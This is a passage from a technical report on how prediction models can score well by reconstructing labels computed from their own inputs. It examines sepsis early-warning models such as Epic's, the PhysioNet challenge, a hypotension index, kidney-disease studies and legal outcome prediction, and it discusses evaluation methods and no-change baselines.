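A decision tree predicts by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the inputs, and it handles thresholds and combinations without special treatment. It can represent the liver rule exactly with four splits. The kidney rule, which a GAM could not express, takes six splits, two on urine output and four on creatinine. Sepsis-3 takes two if the table has columns for suspected infection and the SOFA total. If an analyst suspects that a medical consensus definition determines the label, a shallow tree is probably a better first check than a GAM.

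Decision trees are poorly suited to rules based on sums. To determine whether six separate organ grades total at least 2, a tree that splits on each organ in turn and branches by the running total needs 26 splits, while a GAM needs only six curves in log-odds. Fitting both models is worth the small extra effort because each can detect rules that are difficult to represent with the other.

Scoring each input on its own, for example by its AUROC, is even simpler and takes 43 calculations instead of trillions. Bilirubin would get a perfect score for any yes-or-no version of the liver grade. The method works less well when the rule that defines the label depends on several inputs, as on the general ward, where infection explained only a third of the deviance.

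An analyst can also delete a suspicious column, retrain the model and see how far the score falls. They can compare the fall with the results of *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, which used 600 paired comparisons to measure how much five common data-preparation errors raise the AUROC. The largest increase came from replacing categories with their average label before splitting the data, which added 2.4 points on average and 9.8 points on the worst dataset. Filling in missing values and rescaling before the split had almost no effect. A fall of 20 or 30 points after deleting one column is therefore unlikely to come from such errors, but it could come from a legitimate input that predicts the label very well.

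### Three interventions in an employment tribunal

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) combined deletion with two other experiments in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*. They trained models to predict whether claims before the UK Employment Tribunal succeed. The label is the tribunal's decision, which is not computed from the inputs. But the inputs are summaries of judgments, which judges write after deciding, and phrases such as "claimant failed to" can reveal the outcome. The dataset has 33,158 claims, including 1,128 in the test set.

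The best interpretable model used 5,000 three-word phrases. DeepSeek, a language model, flagged 200 of them (4%) as revealing the outcome. The researchers then measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for wins, losses and other outcomes, in three experiments. With all phrases, the interpretable model scored 62.27.

- A model trained only on the 200 flagged phrases scored 56.07. This tests whether the suspicious inputs are sufficient.
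- The original model scored 60.85 when the researchers removed the flagged phrases from the test set. This tests how much the model relies on them.
- A model trained again without the flagged phrases scored 61.62. This tests whether the remaining inputs contain a usable signal.

With a defining feature, by contrast, the suspicious inputs alone should do as well as the full set, and the score should drop sharply when they are blank, as it did with the patent citations. The third experiment can go either way, since it depends on what else is in the table. In the tribunal data, the flagged phrases were informative but far from sufficient, and the model did almost as well without them. The last two differences are only about a point, which on 1,128 claims could partly be due to chance.

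The study's weak point is the list of phrases. A law professor and a doctoral candidate independently judged a sample of 30 and agreed on 73% of them. DeepSeek agreed with the doctoral candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%, little better than chance. The list therefore probably misses some phrases that reveal the outcome and includes some that don't. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of a common type of claim, which a claimant would know before any hearing. If revealing phrases remain in the text, the score of 61.62 overstates how well a model could predict outcomes beforehand. The GAM test doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of which inputs look suspicious, but it works only if the inputs determine the label almost completely.

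### Tracing the label

The surest method is to find out how the label was made by reading the dataset's documentation or the curator's code, or by asking the curator. This works for labels defined by joint conditions or time windows as well as by simple thresholds, and it shows whether a feature was used to compute the label or is only a very good measurement of the same thing. The statistical tests are most useful when the documentation is missing, or when a company sells the model but keeps the training data private.

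The two approaches can be combined. If a staircase or a tree suggests a known definition, the analyst can write that definition as a program, run it on the inputs and count how often the result differs from the label. If the liver rule reproduced all 404,075 Mannheim labels, there would be little doubt that it defines them. Sepsis-3 may take several attempts, because curators differ in how they set the baseline, the time window and the score for a missing measurement. Examining the rows where the result differs from the label can show what to change. If all of them lack a bilirubin value, the analyst has probably found the right rule but handled missing values differently from the curators.

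## Does predicting the label hours ahead escape the problem?

Predicting the label hours ahead only partly escapes the problem. Many clinical models take a patient's measurements at one time and predict her label some hours later. The measurements that will define the later label do not exist yet, so the model cannot apply the labelling rule to them. But a patient's bilirubin at 14:00 is usually close to her bilirubin at 08:00, which the model has.

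Hagmann and colleagues believe this is enough to bring the problem back, because measurements in a time series correlate with their own earlier values (autocorrelation). The correlation is stronger if curators fill gaps with the last known value. They did not test this belief, since all their experiments predict the label for the same moment as the inputs.

### How present values predict a later label

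Suppose a laboratory measures bilirubin once a day, at midnight, and the data table repeats each result every hour until the next one arrives. A curator computes the liver grade for every hour in the table, and a model predicts the grade six hours ahead.

For 18 of the 24 starting hours, from 00:00 to 17:00, the target hour is on the same day, so it has the same bilirubin value and grade. From 18:00 to 23:00, the target hour comes after the next test, and the grade may have changed. A program that copies the present grade is therefore right at least 75% of the time. If one new result in five changes the grade, the program is right 95% of the time.

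More generally, if the laboratory repeats the test every T hours, the forecast looks h hours ahead (with h no larger than T), and a new result changes the grade with probability q, then

accuracy of copying = 1 − q × h/T

If q is one in five, copying is right 90% of the time at 12 hours and 80% at 24 hours. Rules that use several measurements are less stable. If a label depends on two daily tests taken 12 hours apart, it is certain to stay the same over the next six hours from only 12 of the 24 starting hours. If it depends on hourly blood pressure readings, no starting hour gives that certainty, although blood pressure also tends to stay near its last value.

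When the inputs and the label come from the same moment, the other inputs provably add nothing once the defining features are known. In a forecast they can help, because rising liver enzymes today might indicate that bilirubin will rise tomorrow. They are useless only if the present defining features already contain all the information in the record about their own future values. A forecasting model can therefore benefit from learning more than the definition, but the benefit may be small. In the bilirubin example, copying is wrong for only 5% of the hours, and the other inputs can improve the forecast only in those hours.

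### Forecasting a status or an onset

How much copying helps depends on what the model forecasts. Some models predict status, meaning whether a patient will meet the definition in six hours. Others predict onset, meaning whether a patient who does not meet it now will start to.

In an invented set of 1,000 patient-hours, the patient meets the definition now in 200 and still meets it six hours later in 180 of those. Of the other 800, 20 are positive six hours later. Using the present status as the prediction correctly identifies 180 of the 200 later positives (90%) and 780 of the 800 later negatives (97.5%). The AUROC of a yes-or-no prediction is the average of those two figures, so this prediction scores 0.94 even though it misses all 20 new cases.

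If the developers exclude patients who already meet the definition, a model that copies the current label predicts "no" for all 800 remaining patients, and its AUROC falls to 0.5. Predicting onset therefore removes the simplest form of the problem, but a model can still rank patients by how close their values are to the thresholds. For example, one of the older SIRS criteria is a heart rate above 90, and a patient at 88 is more likely to exceed 90 soon than a patient at 65. Suppose 18 of the 20 new cases have a value near a threshold, compared with 40% of the patients who stay negative. Flagging everyone near a threshold then gives an AUROC of (0.90 + 0.60)/2 = 0.75.

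Such a warning could be useful, but a nurse could get it from an ordinary alarm set slightly below the official threshold. A developer who claims that a model has learned early signs of sepsis therefore needs to show that it does better than such an alarm.

### The forecasters criticised in 2019

The three sepsis models that Schamoni and colleagues called circular were all meant to give early warnings. Henry and co-workers (2015) and Dyagilev and Saria (2016) used the four SIRS measurements as inputs and also computed the label from those measurements over the previous two to eight hours. Nemati and co-workers (2018) used SOFA measurements, including creatinine, bilirubin, platelets and a coma score, both as inputs and to compute the label.

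The reported results don't fit well with the "optimal prediction" that Schamoni and colleagues expect from training on such data. Henry and co-workers reported an AUROC of 0.83 for septic shock, and Nemati and co-workers reported similar figures for sepsis several hours ahead. A model that had reconstructed its labels would score close to 1.00, as the liver network did when its inputs included bilirubin. The sepsis models made many errors, so they were not just applying a known formula.

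This is a good reply to the claim of exact reconstruction, but it doesn't show what the models learned. An AUROC of 0.83 could come from early signs of infection, or largely from values that were already close to the cut-offs. Schamoni and colleagues also report a comparable AUROC for their own model with doctors' judgements as labels, so scores in this range are possible without a label computed from the inputs, although the patients and the target were different.

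A more informative test would have been to compare each model with a baseline that uses only the shared measurements, and then to blank those measurements in the model's inputs and see how much performance remained.

### When the label depends on a doctor's order

Sepsis-3 also counts orders for cultures and antibiotics as suspected infection. If the inputs include these orders, a forecasting model may receive part of the later label before the label turns positive.

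The invented patient from the start of this report had a blood culture at 10:00 and an antibiotic order at 14:00. A model that runs at 11:00 with the culture among its inputs already has one of the two events that make up "suspected infection". Doctors often order antibiotics soon after a culture, so the model can predict the order from that routine. It could predict the label three hours ahead without detecting anything her doctor had not already suspected.

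Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, explain why such a model passes the usual leakage checks. The order is already in the record when the model runs, so the model uses no information from the future. But the order exists because a doctor already suspects something, so it is missing when a warning would help most. They cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models used only administrative data and records of what the care team did, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes. Those models performed nearly as well as published models that used the full record.

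Some such orders are proxy features rather than defining features. For example, doctors often order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis, but Sepsis-3 does not use lactate.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

The best evidence on orders comes from the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The first version is a logistic regression that scores each patient from 0 to 100, and its inputs include antibiotics.

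Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested it on 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They took each patient's highest score before a cut-off time, and varied that cut-off. The "signs of treatment" were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Septic patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
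| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes scores from after the patient had met the criteria for sepsis, so those scores were not forecasts. The fall to 0.62 without them shows how much of the headline figure came from recognising sepsis that the hospital's data already established. In 85% of the septic patients, a sign of treatment appeared before the patient met the criteria. Without the scores that followed those signs, the model did no better than chance.

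The antibiotics input probably doesn't explain the whole second drop. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders, and its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. This drop of 0.09 probably occurred because earlier predictions are harder and rest on less data. The Epic model's AUROC fell by 0.15, and the extra 0.06 roughly indicates how much that model relied on what doctors were doing. Yang and colleagues caution that such differences can't directly measure the contribution of clinical judgement, because the cut-off also changes which patients and time spans count.

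Whether the antibiotics were a defining feature depends on the label. In the Michigan test, patients counted as having sepsis if they met either of two official American definitions. One, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, requires a culture, antibiotics and organ failure. The other, as the study applied it, requires two SIRS criteria and one sign of organ failure, but no clinician's orders. Antibiotics were therefore both an input and part of the test label for patients who qualified through the first definition. Epic had trained the model on a different label, so this overlap doesn't show that the model learned to reproduce either definition.

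Warnings also came late at two county emergency departments, where Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found a median lead time of zero minutes using Sepsis-3 labels (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*). In Becker's Hospital Review, an Epic spokesperson responded to the Michigan study by pointing to hospitals that had reported benefits for patients from the same model. Those benefits would not show that the model forecasts sepsis, because even a model that mostly follows doctors' suspicions could help patients by speeding up treatment that someone has already considered.

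### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which uses an ensemble of decision trees. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. They first counted only the scores from before each patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. They then moved the cut-off to the earliest order for an antibiotic, a lactate test or a culture, if that came sooner.

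| Health system | AUROC before Sepsis-3 | AUROC before the first order | Median warning before Sepsis-3 | Median warning before the first order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.3 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 10.3 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.9 hours | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 4.2 hours | 3.2 hours |

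The drop is only 0.01 to 0.03. Unlike its predecessor, this version can pick out many patients before any of those orders appears in the record. This is strong evidence that it doesn't just flag patients after a doctor has acted. Wong and colleagues also ran the old version on the same encounters, and the new one did better at every site.

Predicting the label hours ahead doesn't rule out reliance on the SOFA half of the definition. The SOFA rise can come before the suspected infection, so some patients may already have had failing organs when the model made its prediction, and only the culture and antibiotics were still needed to meet the definition. Epic's model is trained on the Sepsis-3 label, and its inputs include laboratory values and vital signs (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Cutting off the scores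 at the first order leaves the SOFA measurements in those inputs.

The orders that define the label are easier to establish than the ones the model receives:

| | Version 1, Michigan test | Version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orders or treatments among the inputs | Antibiotics | "Medication administration" and procedures; the published categories do not say whether antibiotics are included |
| Orders or treatments in the test label | Culture and antibiotics, for one of the two definitions | Culture and antibiotics |

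A model can also learn about orders indirectly. Version 2 accepts missing values without filling them in, so a decision tree can in principle split patients by whether they have a particular laboratory result. If lactate is an input, a lactate result shows that somebody ordered the test.

Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts, where doctors could not see the scores. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89, and they report no decrease when they counted only the scores from before the first culture order or the first order for intravenous antibiotics. But they defined Sepsis-3 onset as the time of the qualifying culture or antibiotics. The main analysis had already excluded scores after onset, so the extra restriction could hardly change anything.

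The AUROC fell to 0.75 when the cut-off was the first lactate order, which is more independent, yet the paper's discussion describes no significant degradation. Part of the fall may come from a change in the mix of patients, because the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38, and it tends to rise when a larger share of patients have sepsis. The AUROC was also 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department, without any cut-off at an order. Two-thirds of all encounters were people the emergency department sent home. Few of them had sepsis, and they are easier to tell apart from the very ill.

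Labels that depend on orders distort the test in another way. A correct alert for a septic patient whom nobody cultures and treats counts as a false alarm. When doctors can see the alerts, an alert may also prompt the orders that make the label positive. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems but consider the second limited, because sepsis rates did not change after the switch and the hospitals had already used the old version for alerts.

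Even a model that predicts the label hours ahead may be later than the doctors. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. A model that predicts the label six hours ahead would therefore be an hour later than the average clinician in the survey. Reading a written case is easier than spotting the same patient on a busy ward, so the survey probably overstates how early doctors act in practice.

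### How the test method changes the score

External tests of Epic's first version have produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The tests differed in hospital, label and the method used to turn a series of hourly scores into one figure. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) compares three such methods on the same model and patients. The researchers trained neural networks on MIMIC-IV, an American intensive-care database, to predict sepsis within six hours, then applied the networks to BerlinICU, a dataset of 40,132 intensive-care stays at the Charité hospital in Berlin.

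- Continuous evaluation counts every hourly score before onset, and treats the last six hours before onset as positive. The AUROC was 0.84 on the American test data and 0.67 in Berlin.
- Fixed-horizon evaluation uses one score per patient, six hours before onset. This gave 0.61 in Berlin.
- Peak-score evaluation uses each patient's highest score before onset. The result in Berlin was similar to continuous evaluation.

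The peak score has a bias that matters for the Epic results. Patients without sepsis have no onset, so their scores may continue until they leave, and a longer series is more likely to contain a high value. When the researchers gave the non-septic patients an artificial end point that matched the septic patients' onset times, the peak-score AUROC in Berlin rose by 0.08.

Kamran and colleagues also used each patient's highest score, but they describe no such matching. Their septic patients met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while the others were discharged after a median of 86. With one score every 20 minutes, those times correspond to 15 scores for a septic patient and 258 for a non-septic one. If the scores were independent random numbers, the septic patient would have the higher maximum in only 15 of 273 comparisons on average, giving an AUROC of about 0.05 instead of 0.5. Real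 scores change slowly, so the actual bias would be far smaller. But if the non-septic patients' scores ran until discharge, this bias could explain why the AUROC was slightly below chance, and the model may have predicted sepsis a little better than 0.47 suggests.

The Berlin comparison does not test whether persistent values bring the definition back into the inputs, but this could happen in its data. The researchers carried the last known value forward, and the onset was the hour in which the SOFA score rose. If a curator computes SOFA from carried-forward values, a laboratory-based grade can rise only when a new result arrives, so a model could improve its timing by learning when the hospital does its blood tests. The networks also received columns marking which values were missing, and the researchers note that these columns may encode local habits. A change in those habits could contribute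 to the fall from 0.84 to 0.67.

The labels also differed because Berlin had no culture data, so the researchers inferred infection from a course of antibiotics lasting at least three days. Of the 5,351 stays with such a course, 4,134 (77%) counted as sepsis. A model run at the start of a course would have to predict whether the doctors will continue it, since stopping after two days makes the label negative.

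### What a no-change baseline would show

A no-change baseline assumes that the patient will stay as she is now. For a status forecast, it copies the present label. For an onset forecast, it ranks patients by how close they are to meeting the definition, for example by their current SOFA total. Developers can compute either baseline from data they already have.

The result is easiest to read as the share of the baseline's errors that the model removes:

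skill = (model accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy)

In the bilirubin example, copying was right 95% of the time, so a model with 96% accuracy would have a skill of only 20%. A skill near zero would mean that the other inputs and the trends the network learned added almost nothing beyond copying the present value. A clearly positive skill would show that the model predicts some changes, but not that it works when the defining measurements are missing. Testing that still requires blanking them.

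The useful comparison for the Epic model would be between its scores and the current SOFA total, on the same patients and with the same cut-off before the first order. The main analyses in the Kamran, Wong and Dutta papers do not include this comparison. Wong and colleagues write that version 2 outperforms SOFA, but they cite a separate study for the SOFA figures.

Anaesthetists have made this comparison for blood pressure. Edwards Lifesciences developed the Hypotension Prediction Index, which warns of low blood pressure during surgery some minutes ahead. Its input is the pressure waveform from an artery, and its target is a mean arterial pressure below 65 mm Hg for at least a minute. Averaging the waveform gives the mean arterial pressure, so the target is a threshold on a later value of a quantity the input already contains. Hatib, Jian and colleagues introduced the method in 2018 and reported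 an AUROC of 0.95 for predictions fifteen minutes ahead.

In *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated Due to Selection Bias* (2022), Enevoldsen and Vistisen objected to how that study had chosen its examples. The negative examples came only from periods when the pressure stayed above 75. This left out stable patients with pressures between 65 and 75, who are the hardest to tell apart from patients whose pressure is about to fall.

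Suppose 70 of 100 patients who are about to become hypotensive have a pressure below 75 now, and none of the 100 patients selected as negatives do. An alarm that goes off below 75 then has no false positives. Add 100 stable patients with pressures between 65 and 75, and the same alarm is right for only 70 of the 170 patients it flags, or 41%. Leaving such patients out of the negatives makes a plain pressure alarm look more accurate than it is, and does the same for any index that closely follows the current pressure.

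In 2024, a group that included the index's developers replied. Davies, Sessler and colleagues analysed the same patients both ways, backwards from selected events and forwards from every measurement. The index still predicted hypotension well in the forward analysis, so the selection could not account for most of its performance. The current mean arterial pressure also predicted hypotension well, but that is a separate issue from bias. In the same year, Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues found in a prospective study of patients having non-cardiac surgery that the index predicted hypotension no better than a simple threshold on the current pressure.

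## How common is the problem in published work and public datasets?

Nobody has surveyed published machine learning work across all fields for defining features. Reviews tend to check either where the labels came from or which inputs the models received, but not both, so their figures are easy to overinterpret.

### Sepsis models in intensive care

Hagmann and Riezler cite a 2021 overview of 22 studies that used machine learning to predict sepsis in intensive care. They write that all but one of the studies computed their labels with the deterministic rules of Sepsis-3 or of Sepsis-2, the older definition based on SIRS.

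This is true except for the 2019 model by Schamoni and colleagues, whose labels came from senior doctors. Nine of the other studies used Sepsis-3 and twelve used versions of Sepsis-2, but seven of those twelve also required a diagnosis code for sepsis or infection. People assign these codes, so even a model given all four SIRS measurements could not determine the label with certainty.

Whether the models received the defining measurements is less clear. Hagmann and Riezler point out that the datasets contain all the measurements that the definitions use, but researchers do not have to give their model every column. Three of the four SIRS criteria are vital signs, and 21 of the 22 studies used vital signs as inputs, so nearly all the Sepsis-2 models probably received some of the measurements that defined their labels. SOFA depends more on laboratory tests, and the overview lists laboratory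 values for only four of the nine Sepsis-3 studies. According to Schamoni and colleagues, a fifth study, by Nemati and co-workers, also used them. The other four relied mainly on vital signs and apparently did not include bilirubin, creatinine or platelets.

The scores also suggest that few of these models were given every measurement that defines the label. A model with all of them should have an AUROC close to 1.00 at the moment of onset. Seven studies reported an AUROC for that moment, and six of the values are between 0.79 and 0.92, while the other is 0.99. Partial overlap between the inputs and the defining measurements therefore seems much more common in this literature than the complete overlap in the Heidelberg group's liver experiment.

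The overview also shows that a Sepsis-3 label can depend on measurements taken up to 96 hours before the SOFA score rises. The usual window for the rise is 72 hours long, and each score uses the worst values of the preceding 24 hours, so the label depends on the full 96 hours if the rise comes at the very end of the window. Many patients develop sepsis soon after they arrive in intensive care, so excluding all those measurements from the inputs would leave few patients.

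### The PhysioNet challenge

The best-documented public dataset comes from the 2019 PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge. It covers 40,336 patients from two American hospital systems, with one row per hour and 40 input columns. *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2019) documents both the labelling rule and the inputs, so anyone can compare them.

The rule is a version of Sepsis-3. It requires a blood culture and intravenous antibiotics close together, with the antibiotics continuing for at least 72 hours, and a SOFA rise of two points within 24 hours. The rise must come no more than 24 hours before the suspected infection or 12 hours after it. The inputs cover only part of this:

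| Part of the rule | What the rule uses | What the participants received |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liver | Bilirubin | Bilirubin |
| Clotting | Platelets | Platelets |
| Kidneys | Creatinine, urine output | Creatinine |
| Circulation | Mean arterial pressure, drugs that support it | Mean arterial pressure |
| Lungs | Oxygen pressure in arterial blood, oxygen fraction in the air breathed | Oxygen fraction; oxygen saturation as a proxy |
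| Brain | Coma score | Nothing |
| Suspected infection | Cultures, antibiotics | Nothing |

The public version of the Emory University Hospital data, which make up about half of the public set, lacks some of the defining measurements, although Hagmann and Riezler count these data among those that contain all of them. A participant could compute two of the six organ grades exactly and had no direct information about the infection criterion.

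The timing also limits the overlap. Suppose a patient's SOFA score rises by two points at hour 40, and a nurse draws a blood culture at hour 48, soon followed by a long course of antibiotics. The onset is the earlier of the two, hour 40. The organisers shifted the labels six hours earlier, so the label column changes to 1 at hour 34, before either event. But the data also include the hours after onset, and the scoring rewarded alarms until three hours after it. By then the rise in SOFA may be visible in the inputs.

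The organisers scored programs on a scale where never raising an alarm gets 0 and the best possible program gets 1. In their conference paper on the challenge, which has the same title, Reyna, Josef and colleagues report that 104 teams took part and that the winner scored 0.360. The winning program scored 0.433 and 0.434 on new patients from the two hospital systems that had supplied the training data. On patients from a third system, it scored −0.123, worse than never raising an alarm. The other four teams in the top five also had negative scores on that system.

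This failure is some evidence that the programs had not just learned the rule, since the rule was the same for all three hospital systems. In a longer journal article, also called *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*, Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020) suggest that programs did worse at the third hospital particularly if they had learned local habits of data collection. Poorly chosen alarm thresholds may be another cause. Programs that ranked high by AUROC at the first two hospitals also tended to rank high at the third (the rank correlations were about 0.94), but the ranking by the challenge's own score, which depends on yes-or-no alarms, did not carry over at all.

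The programs may still have relied heavily on bilirubin, creatinine and the other defining columns they had. The papers on the challenge do not report what happens when those columns are blank.

Researchers still train models on these data. *Explainable deep learning for early sepsis detection from ICU time-series data* calls the dataset the state-of-the-art benchmark for sepsis prediction and includes creatinine, mean arterial pressure and the oxygen fraction among its inputs. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* also uses the dataset and notes that the labels combine suspected infection with signs of a SOFA rise.

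Other researchers take a ready-made label from a hospital database. *Early warning for acute pyelonephritis with sepsis*, a study of patients with kidney infections, uses a column that flags Sepsis-3. Its 37 candidate inputs include creatinine and platelets. The researchers took the inputs from the first 24 hours after admission and counted only sepsis that began later. This is a sensible precaution, but abnormal values often persist into the second day.

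### Chronic kidney disease

In kidney research, the inputs are easier to check than the labels. Hossain and colleagues gave each of the 19 studies in their 2026 review a score for the three kinds of leakage they distinguish:

score = 2 × direct + proxy + 2 × temporal

Direct and temporal leakage each add 1 point if present. Direct leakage means that the inputs include a diagnostic measurement, which can be creatinine, albumin in the urine, or the filtration rate that doctors estimate from creatinine. Proxy leakage depends on how strongly another input, such as blood urea nitrogen (also a waste product that the kidneys remove), correlates with one of these measurements. It adds 2 points if the correlation is at least 0.85, 1 if it is between 0.6 and 0.85, and 0 if it is lower. A total of 3 or more is a high score.

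Fourteen studies scored high, with a mean accuracy of 95.48%, compared with 80.16% for the other five. Hossain and colleagues conclude that leakage inflates accuracy by 6 to 24 percentage points. They found no temporal leakage, but most of the studies didn't report the times needed to detect it.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, mainly because the two groups used different data. The eight studies that used the public dataset of 400 Indian patients are all in the high-scoring group. Models do well on that dataset even without the suspicious inputs, as the review's own experiment shows. Hossain and colleagues trained four models without any leaking inputs, then with proxies, and then with the diagnostic measurements. These are the accuracies:

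| Model | Clean | With proxies | With diagnostic measurements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CatBoost | 96.25% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Stacked ensemble | 96.25% | 97.5% | 100% |
| LightGBM | 97.5% | 97.5% | 98.75% |
| AdaBoost | 92.5% | 97.5% | 100% |

The data for this experiment evidently came from the same Indian dataset. Every accuracy is a multiple of 1.25 points, which fits a test set of 80 patients, a fifth of the 400. Including the diagnostic measurements raised accuracy by 1.25 to 7.5 points, which would mean one to six more correct predictions per model. This gain is much smaller than the 15-point gap between the two groups of studies.

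The clean models have an average accuracy of 95.6%, almost exactly the mean of the 14 high-scoring studies. Fourteen studies without leakage could therefore have beaten the other five by the same 15 points if they had used this dataset. The experiment gives no support to the idea that leakage caused the whole gap, but it doesn't show that leakage is harmless either, because models that start at 96% have little room to improve. The comparison also has only five studies on one side, a limitation that Hossain and colleagues acknowledge.

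Some of the ratings are questionable too. In the Indian dataset, the supposed proxies correlate with the diagnostic measurements at only about 0.5 to 0.6. Under the formula, most of these inputs would earn no points, and a study that used them along with creatinine would score a total of only 2. Hossain and colleagues gave the full 2 proxy points anyway, because inputs such as blood urea and haemoglobin all reflect the same kidney damage and can jointly stand in for creatinine. This is medically reasonable, but it means that those studies are in the high-scoring group because of the researchers' judgement rather than the formula.

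There are smaller inconsistencies. The table of ratings marks one study as direct leakage and gives blood urea and haemoglobin as the reason, though neither is among the diagnostic criteria. Another study did use urine albumin but is in the low-scoring group, since direct leakage alone earns only 2 points. And according to the review's count of inputs, three of the five low-scoring studies used urine albumin, although only one got points for it. (For one of the other two, the rating covers only a version of the model without laboratory tests.)

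At least two of the high-scoring studies took their measurements before the outcome, so their models had to forecast it. Readers can't tell from the score alone whether a model did this or was given the creatinine value used to make the current diagnosis.

By the review's ratings, 15 of the 19 studies used diagnostic measurements as inputs. In one of them, the researchers calculated the estimated filtration rate and added it as a new predictor. But this count covers only the inputs, and the review does not report how each dataset got its labels.

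A study can also have a computed label without any defining features among its inputs. For example, a Thai study in the low-scoring group predicts whether a diabetic patient's estimated filtration rate is below 60. This label is computed, but according to the review, the model received none of the diagnostic measurements.

### When half of the rule is missing

Counting defining features among the inputs can also overstate the problem, because such a feature may be of little use without the rest of the rule. For example, in *Machine Learning Models for Point-of-Care Diagnostics of Acute Kidney Injury*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2,846 patients at a hospital in Taipei, all with creatinine above 1.3 mg/dl. A program labeled patients as having acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, if their creatinine had risen to more than 1.5 times an earlier baseline.

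The models received the current creatinine value but not the baseline. A patient with creatinine at 2.0 has the injury if her baseline was 1.0, because the value has doubled, but not if her baseline was 1.8. The current value is a defining feature, but it reveals very little about the label by itself, and in the training data it was similar for patients with and without the injury.

On 1,331 later patients, the models had AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.74, while a program that applied the rule to the baseline and current creatinine values reached 0.94. This gap is unsurprising, because the kidney specialists who labelled the test patients followed nearly the same rule. The models' task was still useful, because many patients arrive without an earlier creatinine result, and Chen and colleagues left out the baseline on purpose so that the models would work for them.

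A reviewer who searched for papers that use creatinine in both the inputs and the label definition would count this study as a case of the problem. But its models could not reconstruct the labeling rule, so they had to learn from other inputs, such as blood cell counts and blood pressure.

### Patent search

Patent researchers often compute their labels. Hagmann and Riezler call grading by citations an established technique for building large datasets. They name only one published system that also used citations to produce its results, Magdy and Jones's system at the CLEF-IP 2010 competition.

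That case was easy to notice because Magdy and Jones followed the principle "keep it simple and straightforward" and appended the cited patents directly to the results of an ordinary text search. Anyone who read their description could see where the extra hits came from. If they had instead given the citations to a neural network as one input among many, the overlap would have been much harder to find. Published cases may therefore be mostly those where the researchers described the method openly. We also can't estimate a rate from one team in one competition.

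### Why teams choose such targets

*Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain why researchers end up with labels that their inputs nearly determine. The researchers interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare about how they chose what to predict. Most had to work with data collected for another purpose. They adjusted the target until it was good enough on several criteria, including whether it measured the right thing, how well a model could predict it and how much work it required.

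The interviewees were often flexible about whether the target measured the right thing, but several had fixed thresholds for predictive performance. One used an AUROC of 0.7 to decide whether to continue with a project. This practice favours defining features, because a model will easily pass the threshold when a simple rule can compute the target from the inputs.

One interviewee's project came close to the problem. The interviewee wanted to predict complications of diabetes and started with a heart condition, which was hard to predict, then switched to a measure of kidney function because it was "strongly related to the biomarkers I had available". Those biomarkers were kidney measurements closely related to the definition of the new outcome, so it was unclear whether the model had found anything beyond that relationship. The interviewee accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate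 a new method, but said it would matter more in a model for clinical use.

Another interviewee, a data scientist, worked with a vet to build a labelling rule from scratch, because animal medicine has no mature system of disease codes. They wrote definitions, looked for animals that the definitions misclassified, and added conditions, for example on the white blood cell count. This took 20 to 30 rounds. The rule was probably better than any label already in the records, and it would cause a problem only if the same blood count were later used as an input. Guerdan and colleagues do not report whether it was.

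Teams also copy targets from earlier projects, partly to make their results comparable. For instance, an interviewee who worked on university admissions suggested predicting whether a student's grade average would exceed 3.0 because other teams had done so. A team that copies a target also copies its labelling rule, but its inputs may differ from the earlier team's.

In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues examined ten papers on clinical decision support tools that use the text of patient records. In three, the target did not match the clinical goal. One team wanted to find the best treatment for back pain but had data only on which treatments patients had been referred to. Another wanted to detect missed depression in cancer patients, but its labels came from diagnoses doctors had made. The third wanted to sort referrals by a hospital's official criteria but trained on older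 decisions that did not always follow them.

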